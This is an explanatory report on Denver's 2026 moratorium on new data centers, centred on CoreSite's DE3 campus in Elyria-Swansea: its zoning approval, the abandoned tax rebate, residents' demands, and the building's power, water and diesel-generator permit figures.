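# Denver's one-year moratorium on new data centers

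## What data centers are and how Denver regulated them before 2026

On May 18, 2026, the Denver City Council voted unanimously to stop accepting and processing applications for new data centers for one year, starting May 21. A data center is a building that houses computer servers and their power and cooling equipment. Denver already had dozens of them but no rules written specifically for them. According to The Gazette's *Denver stops new data centers for 12 months*, officials wanted the year to write such rules, with recommendations from a working group. The moratorium applies to data centers that would be the primary use of a property, not those that support another business there.

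The dispute began with DE3, a data center that the Denver company CoreSite was building in Elyria-Swansea, a north Denver neighborhood. Because of the zoning code, city staff had been able to approve it without a community meeting or a council vote. The objections to the building concern the machinery inside.

### Inside the building

Email, online banking, telehealth, streaming and AI language models run on data centers, according to Government Technology's *Denver City Council Approves Data Center Moratorium*. Their servers sit in racks, surrounded by storage devices and network equipment. Nearly all the electricity a server draws turns into heat, and hot equipment malfunctions or fails, so a data center needs a cooling plant that runs day and night, like the servers.

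A data center also needs its own standby power. When the grid fails, batteries supply power immediately while diesel generators start up, and the generators then run until the grid comes back. They can also run outside emergencies. In 2025, the US Environmental Protection Agency decided to allow up to 50 hours a year of non-emergency running under a financial arrangement with another party, according to *Data Center Impacts on Public Health and Environment* (Vilonen, O’Connor and colleagues, 2026), a memo by the Colorado legislature's nonpartisan staff. Diesel exhaust contains fine particles and nitrogen oxides, so the generators can affect the air nearby.

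A data center's size is usually measured in megawatts (MW), or millions of watts. A megawatt is a rate of electricity use, so a building that draws one megawatt steadily for a day uses 24 megawatt-hours. Vilonen and colleagues equate a gigawatt (1,000 MW) with the power needs of about 750,000 homes, or roughly 750 homes per megawatt. The comparison is imperfect because household demand rises and falls through the day, while a data center's stays fairly level. A data center's load can also jump suddenly, which makes planning the grid harder.

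A data center's power needs depend heavily on who built it and for whom. CoreSite runs colocation data centers, meaning it owns the building and rents space, power and cooling to many customers. Hyperscale data centers, which are very large and usually built for a single big technology company, often draw hundreds of megawatts. Some draw more than a gigawatt. In 2024, these two types together held 74 percent of the country's servers.

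Colorado has few hyperscale data centers. In the Colorado Sun article *What's the status of massive data centers in Colorado?* (Booth, 2026), Howard Geller, founder of the Southwest Energy Efficiency Project, describes the state's data centers as small to medium and mostly leased out. He says this is because developers of the largest sites tend to go where the subsidies are, and more than 30 states offer incentives that Colorado lacks. Much of the national debate about data centers concerns buildings far bigger than any in Denver.

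AI is changing the smaller buildings as well. AI work relies on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that split a job among many small processors working in parallel. A rack of GPU servers uses more electricity and gives off more heat than a rack of conventional servers in the same floor space. This higher power density makes square footage a poor guide to what a building will need. It also gives operators more reason to pipe liquid close to the chips, since liquid carries heat away better than air. Data centers' share of national electricity use rose from 1.9 percent in 2018 to 4.4 percent in 2023, and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a federal research center, projected that it would reach between 6.7 and 12 percent by 2028.

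CoreSite says its buildings do not train AI models. A spokesperson told Axios in *Why Denver's considering a data center moratorium* that the buildings support the AI behind things like voice assistants and navigation apps. Running a finished model often takes GPUs too, so knowing that a building does no training is not enough to determine how much power a rack will draw.

### Cooling with water or without it

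Evaporative cooling removes heat the way sweat does. Warm water from the building flows to a cooling tower, where some of it evaporates and carries heat away. This uses less electricity than cooling with compressors and fans, but the evaporated water is lost to the local system instead of returning through the sewers for treatment and reuse.

In closed-loop cooling, the same liquid circulates repeatedly, picking up heat near the servers and releasing it elsewhere. The building's water use depends on how the heat leaves the loop, although people often take "closed-loop" to mean that the building uses almost no water. If the heat leaves through air-cooled equipment, no water evaporates. If the loop ends at a cooling tower, the building can use a lot of water even though the liquid inside the loop never leaves it. A mixed system, called adiabatic assist, relies on outside air in cool weather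 and uses water to pre-cool that air in hot weather.

Engineers compare these systems with two ratios. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the building's total electricity use divided by the electricity that reaches the computing equipment, so a lower number means less overhead. Water use efficiency (WUE) is the water consumed per unit of electricity that the computing equipment uses, and again lower is better. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated both for the common systems, and Vilonen and colleagues summarize the results this way:

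| Cooling system | Electricity overhead (PUE) | Water used on site (WUE) |
|---|---|---|
| Air-cooled chillers | High | None |
| Water-cooled chillers with cooling towers | Moderate | High |
| Outside air | Moderate | None |
| Water from a river, lake or ocean | Low | High |
| Liquid cooling with adiabatic assist | Low | Low |

Cooling with outside air works only where the climate is cold and dry. Most of the other systems trade water use against electricity use, but power plants use water too. In 2023, US data centers consumed about 66 billion liters of water on site, and generating their electricity consumed nearly 800 billion liters more. A data center that replaces evaporative cooling with a system that draws more power may therefore shift some of its water use to power plants. How much it shifts depends on the grid, because coal and gas plants need water for cooling, while wind and solar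 use none once installed.

### How Denver approved a building

Denver adopted its current zoning code in 2010. The code divides land into zone districts and determines which uses each district allows. (An older code still governs about 17 percent of the city.)

Before constructing a commercial building in Denver, a developer must get city staff to approve a site development plan, which describes the project in detail. Staff check the drawings against city codes, including those for structure, wiring, fire safety and drainage. The developer also needs a zoning permit, which confirms that the proposed use and building comply with the zoning code. If the project is already in site plan review, the city employee coordinating that review also handles the zoning permit. According to the City of Denver's *Apply for Commercial Zoning Permits*, "staff will issue the zoning permit" if the plans meet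 the code and the applicant has paid the fee. The developer must then get a building permit within 180 days or apply for the zoning permit again.

In that process, staff have little room to refuse a use by right, meaning a project that the zoning code already allows on the site. They check whether the plans comply, without considering whether the neighborhood wants the building, and there is no public hearing or council vote. Other projects get more scrutiny. A planned unit development, which is a custom set of zoning rules for one site, needs the council's approval, and the City of Denver's *Zone District Descriptions and Definitions* promises residents "considerable input" into it. The city's separate review of large developments, usually those over five acres, includes a community information meeting.

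Denver approved DE3 as a use by right. In February, a planning department spokesperson told The Denver Gazette (*Denver plans moratorium on new data centers*) that staff had approved the project in a General Industrial (I-B) district as "Wholesale Trade or Storage, General." The department gave Axios essentially the same category. At the May vote, Councilman Kevin Flynn said he thought the city had approved DE3 under a general category of "storage and trade facilities," which in his view did not describe the building.

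Denver's zoning administrator can issue a formal determination on a use the zoning code doesn't list. A determination can be appealed to the Board of Adjustment within 15 days, according to the City of Denver's *Denver Zoning Code* page. The department did not mention such a determination in either of its statements about DE3.

So a data center entered the system as a kind of warehouse. The two can look alike from the street, but a warehouse doesn't need a cooling plant that runs all night or a bank of diesel generators. A city that wants to treat them differently must first define a data center. A draft posted by BirminghamWatch (2026), an Alabama news outlet, defines one as a facility used mainly to process, manage, store and transmit digital data. It distinguishes this from an "accessory" data center, which serves only the main business on the same lot. With such a definition in its code,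 a city can set conditions for data centers, such as a minimum distance from homes.

Denver had no such conditions, but other laws still applied. Councilman Darrell Watson, whose district includes Elyria-Swansea, said in Denver7's *Denver city leaders launch data center working group* that the CoreSite building remained subject to the same air, energy and water regulations as any other industrial facility. Watson's complaint in Mile High CRE's *Denver Forming Working Group Around Data Centers* that Denver "does not properly regulate data centers" is more accurate than saying the city did not regulate them at all.

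### Who decides what

The council writes the city's ordinances, including the zoning code. Mayor Mike Johnston runs the departments that carry them out, including Community Planning and Development, which reviews plans and applies the code. The council could change the rules for future buildings, but it had no vote on a building that met the existing rules.

Water comes from Denver Water, a public utility with its own board. Its chief executive, Alan Salazar, told The Denver Gazette in February that it was vitally important for the utility to understand how data centers would affect water delivery and supply, and that it was still assessing this. Allen Best, who publishes the energy journal Big Pivots, recalled in Pagosa Daily Post's *How to View Denver’s Proposed Moratorium on Data Centers* that a couple of years earlier Denver Water had not expected many data centers. Forecasts then put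 them on the edge of the metropolitan area.

Denver has less control over electricity. Xcel Energy, an investor-owned company, supplies it, and the state's Public Utilities Commission (PUC) regulates Xcel's rates and plans. If a data center needs a new substation or power plant, the PUC has the main say over how much of the cost other customers pay. State lawmakers could have set their own rules in 2026, but both competing bills failed, which left the matter with the PUC.

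The Colorado Department of Public Health and Environment regulates air pollution, including emissions from diesel generators. The Federation of American Scientists' *Coloradans Should Require Data Center Measurements They Can Trust* argues that the department is also well placed to support mandatory reporting of data centers' electricity and water use. These figures are hard to get because operators tend to treat them as proprietary.

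Denver's strongest tool is therefore its control over land. The city can use zoning to decide where a data center may go and to set conditions for building one there, but it cannot set Xcel's prices.

### The data centers Denver already had

There seems to be no agreed count of Denver's data centers. Alex Foster, a spokesperson for the planning department, told Axios in early March that 46 were operating in the city. At the May council meeting, Councilwoman Serena Gonzales-Gutierrez, one of the moratorium's sponsors, put the number at 50. Neither explained how they arrived at their figure, and 50 may be rounded.

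Other counts differ more, for clearer reasons. Baxtel's *Denver Data Center Market*, an industry directory, lists 69 facilities totaling 330 MW, but it covers a market that extends beyond the city limits. Geography cannot fully explain the difference, because Vilonen and colleagues count only about 57 facilities in all of Colorado. The sources must also differ in what they include. One list might count a rented floor in an office tower, a company's private server room, or a building that mainly houses telecommunications equipment, while another leaves them out. Permit records could not resolve the difference because the zoning code had no data center category to file them under.

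In Foster's figures, only five of the 46 data centers filled entire buildings, which ranged from 53,000 to 188,000 square feet. The rest presumably share buildings with other tenants, which may be why many residents never noticed them. The Denver Gas and Electric Building downtown contains a CoreSite data center, and Johnston recorded a video in front of it supporting the moratorium, according to The Center Square's *Denver plans to block development of new data centers*.

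Much of this space is in the middle of the city. Councilman Chris Hinds said that about half of Denver's data centers, at least by square footage, were in his council district, District 10, which includes Union Station, the Golden Triangle and Congress Park. Watson was instead worried about the industrial districts where the code allowed new data centers by right, many of them in or beside communities of color. DE3 is in one of those districts, close to dense housing and a health center.

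## CoreSite's campus in Elyria-Swansea, from tax request to protest (2024 to February 2026)

CoreSite bought the land for DE3 in December 2022. Data Center Dynamics, a trade publication, found public records listing a price of $33.15 million for 13.6 acres, while CPR News' *Does the AI boom threaten local air quality?* (2025) gives $33.5 million. A concrete plant had operated there for 70 years before it closed sometime after 2018. CoreSite, a subsidiary of the cell-tower company American Tower, already ran two small data centers in central Denver, DE1 and DE2. It wanted DE3 close to them because shorter distances cut delays for customers. Company spokesperson Megan Ruszkowski told CPR News that the site was also one of the few undeveloped parcels in the city with suitable zoning.

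In late 2023, CoreSite announced that it had conceptual approval for three buildings with about 600,000 square feet and 60 MW of capacity, according to APMdigest's *CoreSite Announces Major Expansions in New York and Denver Data Center Campuses*. The first building, DE3, would have 18 MW. CoreSite and Stonepeak, an investment firm that owns a stake in CoreSite, planned to develop it for more than $250 million.

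Press reports in 2024 put DE3 at 97,000 square feet, CoreSite put it at 180,000 in an October 2025 release, and its website now lists about 170,000. The planned capacity stayed at 18 MW, so the building probably didn't grow that much between announcements. The lowest figure may count only part of the floor space. The campus also goes by two addresses, 4900 and 5050 N. Race Street.

### The $9 million request

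In 2024, CoreSite asked Denver to return part of the tax that the campus would generate, and it negotiated terms with the city's economic development office. According to the office's presentation, quoted by 9NEWS, the city would return half of the sales and use tax that came directly from developing and establishing the campus. The agreement would last 15 years, or until the city had returned $9 million.

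Sales tax applies to goods bought in the city, and use tax generally applies to goods that a business buys elsewhere and uses there. Building a data center requires large purchases of steel, cable and cooling equipment, and its customers fill it with servers that they replace every five to ten years. Under the agreement, CoreSite would have received back half of the eligible tax until it reached the cap, which would have happened once the project had generated $18 million in such tax. The city would have kept everything after that.

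The economic development office projected up to $2.25 billion of investment, up to 75 new jobs and an average of 175 construction jobs a day. It also projected more than $200 million in additional local tax revenue over 20 years. These projections covered the whole campus, including its customers' spending. If the other two buildings cost about as much per megawatt as DE3, all three would cost roughly $1 billion, so much of the $2.25 billion was presumably equipment that customers would buy. The jobs also depended on the later buildings. CoreSite plans to hire about 20 long-term employees at DE3, according to *Community Questions*, the company's set of answers about the building.

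Descriptions of the $200 million have changed over time. The city's presentation attributed it to "the project and its customers." CPR News described it as property tax. CoreSite's community page now lists it as sales and use tax from DE3, plus $5.5 million a year in property tax. But the company's question-and-answer document attributes the $200 million to the "DE3 campus." The original projection assumed three buildings, and CoreSite doesn't expect to build the second and third before 2030. DE3 alone would therefore produce $200 million only if it did far better than the city projected.

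City staff took the proposal to the council's Business, Arts, Workforce, Climate and Aviation Services Committee on August 28, 2024. (CPR News dates the hearing to October, the month of CoreSite's second neighborhood meeting.) Members asked questions for more than an hour, according to Government Technology's *Denver Data Center Won’t Pursue Tax Breaks Amid Concern*. They asked why a city trying to use water and power more efficiently should subsidize a campus that could need up to 805,000 gallons of water a day and more electricity than Denver's airport. CoreSite replied that its buildings rarely came near their maximums.

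Citizen Portal, a website that uses AI to summarize public meetings, gives more of the exchange, though its summaries can contain errors. In *Data center debate ignites over community impact and incentives* (2024), council members complain that they lack detailed information about the campus's energy demand and shouldn't have to vote without it. One member asks CoreSite to involve residents more and to learn from past injustices in how governments built infrastructure. A company representative argues that Denver has to compete with states that offer better terms, and cites Loudoun County, Virginia, as a place that data centers made prosperous. The representative also says that data centers bring in far more revenue than traditional warehouses and put little strain on local services. City planners later approved the building in a category meant for wholesale trade and storage.

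Air pollution, which later became the neighborhood's main complaint, barely came up. When one member raised it, CoreSite vice president Erick Bromfield said the company's buildings were "not really too different from a big office building, 99% of the time." Councilwoman Sarah Parady told CPR News that she "could not see the logic" of a tax credit for such a user, given the water and electricity figures.

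CoreSite withdrew the request after the committee postponed its vote twice. By early November 2024, Construction Reporter's *New Data Center Project is Only the Latest in Company’s Growing Map* had described the tax break as abandoned. Ruszkowski said the loss would have "a meaningful impact on the project's finances" but that CoreSite would go ahead with the first building. She did not rule out asking for help with later phases, for which she said city support would be crucial.

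CoreSite could go ahead without the rebate because the rebate needed a vote of the full council, while the building needed only the approval of city staff. Cole reports in *Colorado killed its only data center water bills* that Council President Amanda Sandoval apologized to the neighborhood in May 2026 for not stopping the data center when CoreSite asked for the money. Refusing the rebate would not have stopped it, however. The council might have offered the money in exchange for conditions on water or generators, but it lost that chance when CoreSite withdrew its request.

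CoreSite had told the committee that it needed the tax relief to stay competitive, but it built DE3, the first of the three buildings, without it. Denver would have been paying for a building it got anyway. It's less clear whether the rebate was necessary for the other two. CoreSite now says that their timing depends on customer demand, and it's hard to tell how much a rebate would have changed that.

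### Approval without a vote

The city apparently approved the site development plan in March 2025. Denver7's undated *Data Center could use more power than DIA* cites a planning department spokesperson for the month, March "of this year." State air regulators issued a *Construction Permit* (2025) for 14 diesel generators, dated July 17, 2025. Neither decision went before the council. DE3 was a use by right, so CoreSite needed no rezoning.

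Accounts differ on how much of the campus the city has approved. CoreSite says the site development plan covers all three buildings, while the planning department told Axios that it had not yet permitted the later phases. Both can be true, because the plan covers the whole site and each building then needs its own permits. Some press reports missed this distinction and said the city had permitted a three-building data center.

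At a public meeting in February 2026, Alfonso Espino, an organizer with the GES Coalition, asked why the planning department hadn't required a large development review for the site, which is almost three times the usual five-acre threshold. The Denver Gazette's *Denver’s Elyria-Swansea residents fight new data center* reports the question but no answer from the city. The review would have guaranteed residents a meeting before the city approved the plan, though it would not have let them veto a use by right.

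State Senator Julie Gonzales, a Democrat who represents the area, told a legislative hearing in March 2026 that "even local council members had no idea what was taking place" (quoted in Oldham, 2026, *As states spend millions to woo data centers*). Her remark goes too far, because a council committee had the campus's power and water figures in August 2024 and questioned CoreSite about the project for more than an hour. But the council had no vote on the project once the rebate was gone. At a committee meeting two weeks after Gonzales spoke, Councilman Paul Kashmann partly blamed the city, saying it had not done enough to regulate in advance.

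### What residents heard, and when

CoreSite says its contact with the neighborhood began in June 2024, when it held a public meeting with Councilman Darrell Watson. The city did not require that meeting, according to Citizen Portal's *Data center project set to transform Denver economy* (2024). CoreSite held another meeting with Watson in October 2024 and a job fair in July 2025. It also says it met with the GES Coalition several times, answered written questions, and gave the mayor and council members tours. Asked why it waited so long to talk to the community, the company says it had to follow the city's planning steps before it could share features such as the building layout.

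Notice therefore came about nine months before the city approved the site plan, but it didn't reach everyone with a reason to care. Pam Valenza is the chief health officer of Tepeyac Community Health Center, a nonprofit clinic less than a block from the site. Until the summer of 2025, she assumed that the excavators outside were working on affordable housing for seniors, which the clinic's redevelopment partners had long planned. She learned from a social media post that they were digging for a data center.

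Residents who did attend the meetings complained about the answers. Ana Varela of the GES Coalition told CPR News that in October 2024 CoreSite did not fully address questions about light, noise and air pollution. When organizers followed up in writing, the company replied that the building would meet all zoning and air quality requirements and that the generators wouldn't run "often," because it expected reliable power from Xcel. That reply did little for residents who thought the law too weak. Varela wanted regular meetings and air monitors along the fence.

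CoreSite also described DE3 differently to different audiences. Its October 2025 release presented the building partly as a response to demand for AI, according to Axios. In its answers to residents, CoreSite says DE3 is not an AI data center, a term it reserves for hyperscale buildings. The statements are compatible because customers can run AI services in rented space, but together they could leave residents unsure what the servers would be used for.

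CoreSite says it received its permit a year before the senior housing did and did not initially know the housing would be so close. Valenza's account, however, suggests that people in the neighborhood had known about the housing plans for a long time. CoreSite might not have found the plans by searching permits, but it would have learned of them by talking to the clinic.

### Globeville and Elyria-Swansea

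Metal smelters brought heavy industry to this part of Denver in the 1870s. Factories followed, drawn by the railroads and later the highways. The smelters left contaminated soil and groundwater across an area that is now the Vasquez Boulevard/I-70 Superfund site, part of the federal program for cleaning up the country's most polluted places. The site covers four square miles according to CPR News, or 4.5 according to the GES Coalition.

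The highways also run through the neighborhoods. Residents fought the expansion of Interstate 70, warning that it would make the air worse, but the state finished the project in 2023. As part of a settlement over the expansion, the state paid for a health study, published in February 2025. The study confirmed that asthma hospitalizations were significantly more common in the neighborhood than the Denver average, and concluded that air pollution probably contributed to the higher rate of childhood asthma. The Colorado Sun also lists the Suncor oil refinery, a Purina pet food plant and an Xcel gas-fired power station as sources of pollution in the area.

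Industrial or commercial businesses occupy more than two-thirds of the land in GES, compared with one-third in Denver as a whole. About half the residents have low incomes, and most are people of color. On February 24, 2026, CoreSite filed an environmental justice summary with the state health department, describing the people around the site and the existing pollution there. According to Oldham, the filing ranks residents' exposure to toxic air pollutants above that of 93 percent of Colorado's census tracts, and their exposure to particle pollution above that of 100 percent, which must mean at or very near the top after rounding.

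Former councilwoman Candi CdeBaca has called the local ZIP code, 80216, the most polluted in America. CoreSite's filing compares places only within Colorado, so it can't settle that claim. Oldham's wording, that 80216 ranks among the nation's most polluted ZIP codes, is safer. The argument over DE3 depends on how much a new source adds to air that is already bad, and on the share of the risk that falls on people who had little say in it, rather than on the ZIP code's exact rank.

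The building's generators stand yards from the unfinished senior housing. The building is across the street from a park, Valenza's clinic and Viña Apartments, an affordable housing complex. Mitzki Reyes, who lives at Viña with her granddaughter, looked at the construction site and told KNPR (2025), "Tight quarters, huh?" Another tenant, Julia Mote, told CPR News that pollution already left a black film on her windows and said, "They do this kind of stuff in the poorer neighborhoods."

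CoreSite responds that the site was industrial long before it arrived, and that a data center has little impact by local standards. Ruszkowski pointed to a nearby shop that tests heavy trucks' diesel emissions, where engines run far more often than DE3's generators will. The company also says it removed 2,454 cubic yards of asbestos-contaminated material from the old concrete plant at a cost of nearly $743,000. It has promised wider sidewalks, a public plaza and 75 trees, and has contributed $50,000 to a recreation center and a Boys and Girls Club. The cleanup benefits the neighborhood, but the comparison with the truck shop is a weaker argument because residents would breathe the exhaust from both.

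### The Good Neighbor Proposal

On February 13, 2026, residents delivered a Good Neighbor Proposal to CoreSite, signed by 215 people who lived near the campus. The GES Coalition, which runs a land trust for affordable housing, wanted a contract that residents could enforce. In an online petition, the coalition rejected "PR, voluntary promises, or private conversations" as a substitute.

El Semanario (2026) published the demands in detail. The residents wanted them to cover the finished campus, not only DE3:

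- CoreSite would use no nondisclosure agreements. It would publish, and keep updating, figures on the campus's power demand, cooling, water use, generators and emergency plans, giving actual volumes as well as percentages.
- CoreSite and its customers would pay for every grid upgrade that the campus made necessary. If it needed a new substation, CoreSite would build that before drawing more power.
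- The generators would meet Tier 4 Final, a stricter federal emissions standard than the Tier 2 standard in the state permit. They would run only in emergencies, apart from tests, and within fixed limits on hours. Independent monitors at the fence would publish their readings, and CoreSite would pay penalties for exceeding the limits.
- Water use would have a binding cap. CoreSite would use as little drinking water as possible and report each month how much water it took in and how much it discharged.
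- No customer could use the building for mass surveillance, deportation operations or military decision systems.
- Residents would oversee the agreement, with access to the data and with lawyers and technical experts whom they chose and CoreSite paid for.

Residents also asked for an independent analysis of the campus's effects on health, Oldham reports, covering emissions, noise, traffic, water and emergency plans.

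Some of the residents' demands were feasible. CoreSite says that if it builds the other two buildings, it will pay the full cost of a dedicated substation and of grid upgrades directly attributable to it, which is close to what residents asked for. Disclosure would require little of CoreSite, which has already published DE3's maximum power and water use. Cleaner generators would have been harder, because by February the company held a state permit for Tier 2 engines, and switching would have been a voluntary and probably expensive change to a building well under construction.

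The limits on customers would be the hardest to carry out. CoreSite's buildings house dozens of customers each, and it expects state and local government agencies to be among those at DE3. The company would have to find out what each customer's servers did and be willing to evict some customers. No zoning rule or air permit gives residents a say over CoreSite's customers, which may be why they put the limits in a private contract. The demand also reflects a concern about surveillance of immigrants, which the debate over water and diesel can hide. The Colorado Sun found that neighbors saw data centers as both a tool for that surveillance and an environmental burden.

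The residents gave CoreSite until 5 p.m. on February 24 to reply in writing and name the people with authority to negotiate. They also wanted the company to publish its figures within 15 days and to meet a neighborhood delegation within 30 days to settle the operating limits and a draft agreement. The first deadline fell half an hour before a public meeting that CoreSite had agreed to attend.

### The February 24 town hall

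Hundreds of people came to the meeting, a day after Mayor Mike Johnston announced plans for a moratorium that would not affect DE3. CoreSite did not attend, citing "some developments over the weekend" and the safety of its staff in a statement to The Denver Gazette. According to *Data center developer skips out on Denver town hall*, the company told Denver7 that social media conversations about the event had worried its leadership, but it did not elaborate.

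The damage to CoreSite's standing is clearer. Espino said the coalition had spent months getting the company to commit to a public meeting and learned only on the day of the meeting that it would not come. Espino told Axios the absence was "a really big slap in the face." Residents had come with questions about generators and water that only the company could fully answer.

Watson moderated, and representatives of Denver Water, Xcel, the planning department and the state health department took the questions instead. The health department, which had issued the air permit seven months earlier, said it did not know all the health and environmental effects of data centers and was studying them. Watson promised to write environmental impacts into the zoning code for future projects.

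Many in the room were more concerned about CoreSite's campus than about future projects. Espino asked why the city wasn't talking about refusing the second and third buildings outright. Hamilton Nickoloff, a candidate for Watson's council seat, said that community meetings should come before permits and that CoreSite should pay the full cost of its water and electricity. Morey Wolfson, an energy policy analyst who once worked at the PUC, warned that the campus could draw about 200 MW, roughly three times CoreSite's own figure for all three buildings. He hoped the city would admit it had made a mistake by "fast-tracking" the project. DE3 seems to have gone through the ordinary process for a use by right, and residents objected to that process.

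After the meeting, CoreSite said it wanted a binding agreement with its neighbors, and it entered city-sponsored mediation. When asked whether it would sign the coalition's version, the company said it hoped the mediation would lead to a "mutually acceptable agreement." CoreSite wrote in its *DE3 Construction Update* (2026), a June 25 notice about generator tests, that it was still working toward one. By then it had installed six of the 14 generators.

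In early December 2026, CoreSite's community page still described the two sides as "exploring" a Good Neighbor Agreement and gave late 2026 as the opening date for DE3. CoreSite said on the page that it had started the process voluntarily. The page listed no agreed terms or date for reaching them.

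## How much power and water the CoreSite building uses, and what its generators emit

DE3's opening date has slipped. In October 2025, CPR News reported that the building would be fully operational by mid-2026. CoreSite later told residents to expect completion in the summer, and by early December its website listed late 2026. The available figures for DE3's power and water use are therefore CoreSite's design maximums and forecasts, not metered readings from ordinary operation.

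### Electricity

CoreSite designed DE3 for up to 18 MW of "compute power." *Denver DE3*, a CoreSite sales brochure, lists the same 18 MW as "critical" power, meaning power available to customers' computing equipment, and lists 60 MW of critical power for all three planned buildings. A full DE3 would draw more than 18 MW from the grid, because cooling, lighting and electrical losses also use power. Each 0.1 of power usage effectiveness (PUE, the ratio of a building's total power to its computing power) above 1.0 would add 1.8 MW.

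That may explain some of the other published figures. Converge Digest's *CoreSite Tops Off New Denver Data Center* gives 20 MW for DE3, and CoreSite's answers to residents give 66 MW for all three buildings at full load. Both are about 10 percent above the critical figures. The difference could be an allowance for cooling, though neither source says so and 10 percent would be a low overhead. The highest of the company's figures, 75 MW, comes from Denver7, which said it covered a campus that "includes two other buildings throughout Denver." If that wording is right, the 75 MW includes CoreSite's two older data centers downtown. Denver7 also put the airport's use at around 45 MW. DE3 alone would need less than half of that, and only the larger totals exceed it.

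If DE3's computing equipment ran at 18 MW all year, it would use 157,680 megawatt-hours. Reporters' estimates of how many homes 18 MW can power differ widely. Oldham says up to 12,000, depending on location and climate, which implies about 13 megawatt-hours per home a year. Plautz (2026), in *The data center debate comes to Denver*, says nearly 20,000, which implies about 8.

The higher number fits Colorado better. The average home in the state used 674 kilowatt-hours a month in 2024, or about 8.1 megawatt-hours a year, according to the federal EIA table *2024 Average Monthly Bill*. At full load, DE3 would use as much electricity as roughly 19,500 such homes. An estimate of 12,000 would be right only if each home used a quarter more than the US average of 10.4 megawatt-hours a year.

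CoreSite says its data centers use, on average, around half the power and water they are designed for, because customers don't all reach their maximum at once. At half load, DE3's computing equipment would use as much electricity as about 9,700 Colorado homes. DE3's actual use could differ from the company average, depending on who rents the space and what they run there.

### Water

DE3 has water-cooled chillers connected to cooling towers, the combination that uses a lot of water on site. The state air permit lists five towers. The brochure also mentions "water-side economization," which means the towers can chill the water in cold weather with little help from the compressors. This saves electricity, but the towers still evaporate water. CoreSite told residents that it generally prefers water cooling to air cooling because water cooling takes less power.

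CoreSite puts DE3's maximum water use at 230,000 gallons a day and the maximum for all three buildings at 805,000. CPR News reported up to 275,000 gallons for the first building. That is close to a third of 805,000, so it may come from an earlier estimate that divided the campus total evenly. CoreSite now expects DE3 to use 115,000 gallons on an average day, apparently by applying its usual 50 percent to the maximum.

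CoreSite's maximum of 230,000 gallons of water a day is about what a full building would be expected to need. Removing a kilowatt-hour of heat by evaporation takes about 1.5 liters of water. CoreSite says about 75 percent of its cooling water evaporates, and cooling towers have to drain some of the rest because minerals build up in it. The building would therefore need about 2 liters for each kilowatt-hour its computing equipment uses. At full load, that equipment would use 432,000 kilowatt-hours a day, so the maximum, about 871,000 liters, also gives a water use efficiency (WUE) of about 2 liters per kilowatt-hour.

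It is also a lot of water for that much electricity. *Health-Informed Computing* (Han, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a study of data centers' effects on health, puts US data centers' electricity use in 2023 at 176 billion kilowatt-hours. The 66 billion liters of water they used on site that year comes to less than 0.4 liters per kilowatt-hour. That is about a fifth of DE3's ratio, because many data centers evaporate little or no water. A Congressional Research Service report (2026) cites an estimate of roughly 530,000 gallons a day for a 100 MW data center, averaged across cooling methods, which would scale down to about 95,000 gallons a day for 18 MW.

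Comparisons with household water use again depend on the estimate used. Oldham divides DE3's maximum of 230,000 gallons a day by Denver Water's estimate of 50 gallons per person a day and gets 4,600 residents. In a June 2026 fact check for the Colorado Sun, Cassis Tingley uses another Denver Water figure, roughly 200 gallons a day for a single-family home, which would make DE3's maximum equal to the use of 1,150 homes. The two comparisons agree only if four people live in each home, but the 50-gallon estimate may leave out lawn watering.

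At CoreSite's expected average, DE3 would use 42 million gallons of water a year. Multiplying the daily maximum by 365 gives 84 million gallons, but the building would use that much only if it were full every day and its towers evaporated as much water in winter as in summer. Customers' demand varies, and cold air removes some of the heat without evaporation.

The maximum still matters to a water utility, which has to size its pipes and treatment plants for the days of highest demand. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (2026), a paper on data centers and public water systems, finds that a large data center with evaporative cooling can often need more than a million gallons on a summer day, and that many US water systems lack the spare capacity. DE3's maximum is less than a quarter of a million gallons, and Denver's system is large. Tingley reports that Denver Water's customers use 180 million gallons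 a day, with data centers using less than 1 percent of it. DE3 at its maximum would add about 0.13 percent to daily use, and the full campus 0.45 percent.

Will Toor, director of the Colorado Energy Office, told The Denver Gazette that AI's energy use would be a significant share of the state's electricity demand but that "the water use is not." He is right about the scale, based on these figures. Residents could still reasonably object to a water-cooled building, because Denver declared a Stage 1 drought, with watering restrictions, in the same month it passed the moratorium.

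For comparison, CoreSite says one peach grower in Palisade, in western Colorado, uses about 288,000 gallons of water a day, and a soft drink plant once proposed near the airport would have used 3.4 million. The plant is the better comparison because it would presumably have used the same kind of treated city water all year, while orchards need irrigation mainly in the growing season.

### What the air permit allows

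The state permit covers 14 Kohler diesel engines of 5,040 horsepower each. Together they could produce about 52 MW of mechanical power, nearly three times DE3's computing load, which leaves a wide margin even after allowing for cooling and spare units. In April 2026, Oldham described 14 generators at the building, but CoreSite had only six in place by June and plans to add the rest as the building fills.

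The *Construction Permit* sets these annual limits for all the engines combined:

- 24.9 tons of nitrogen oxides (NOx), which irritate the lungs and help form ozone and fine particles
- 9.7 tons of carbon monoxide
- 3.7 tons of volatile organic compounds, which also help form ozone
- 181,679 gallons of diesel

Each engine may also run for up to 500 hours a year, but the fuel limit prevents all 14 from running that long at full load. If they did, they would emit about 232 tons of NOx, and the whole facility must stay below 25 tons a year. The permit classifies DE3 as a "synthetic minor" source of NOx, which means it avoids the stricter rules for major polluters by accepting enforceable limits.

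The permit has no tonnage limit for particles, the part of diesel exhaust that most worries many residents, but it applies a federal limit of 0.2 grams per horsepower-hour. At that limit, one engine running at full load would emit about 2.2 pounds of particles an hour. The permit also limits how dark the smoke may be, which an observer must check for at least six minutes within 180 days of each engine's startup. CoreSite calculates emissions of the gases by multiplying the fuel burned by the manufacturer's emission factors. The permit doesn't require air monitors at the fence.

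State regulators noted in the permit that DE3 is in an area that has had trouble meeting ozone standards and in a "Cumulatively Impacted Community," a state designation. Both facts triggered a requirement for "reasonably available" pollution controls. The state decided that the ordinary federal rules for emergency engines already met this requirement, so the location did not lead to cleaner engines.

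Outside emergencies, CoreSite may run the engines only for maintenance and testing. It may run at most two at a time, only between 7 a.m. and 7 p.m., and each for no more than 25 hours a year. In its answers to residents, CoreSite shortens the last rule to "testing up to 25 hours per year," which omits that the limit applies to each engine. The 14 engines may run for a combined 350 hours a year, so neighbors could have an engine running nearby for 175 hours if CoreSite always tested in pairs, or 350 if it tested them one at a time.

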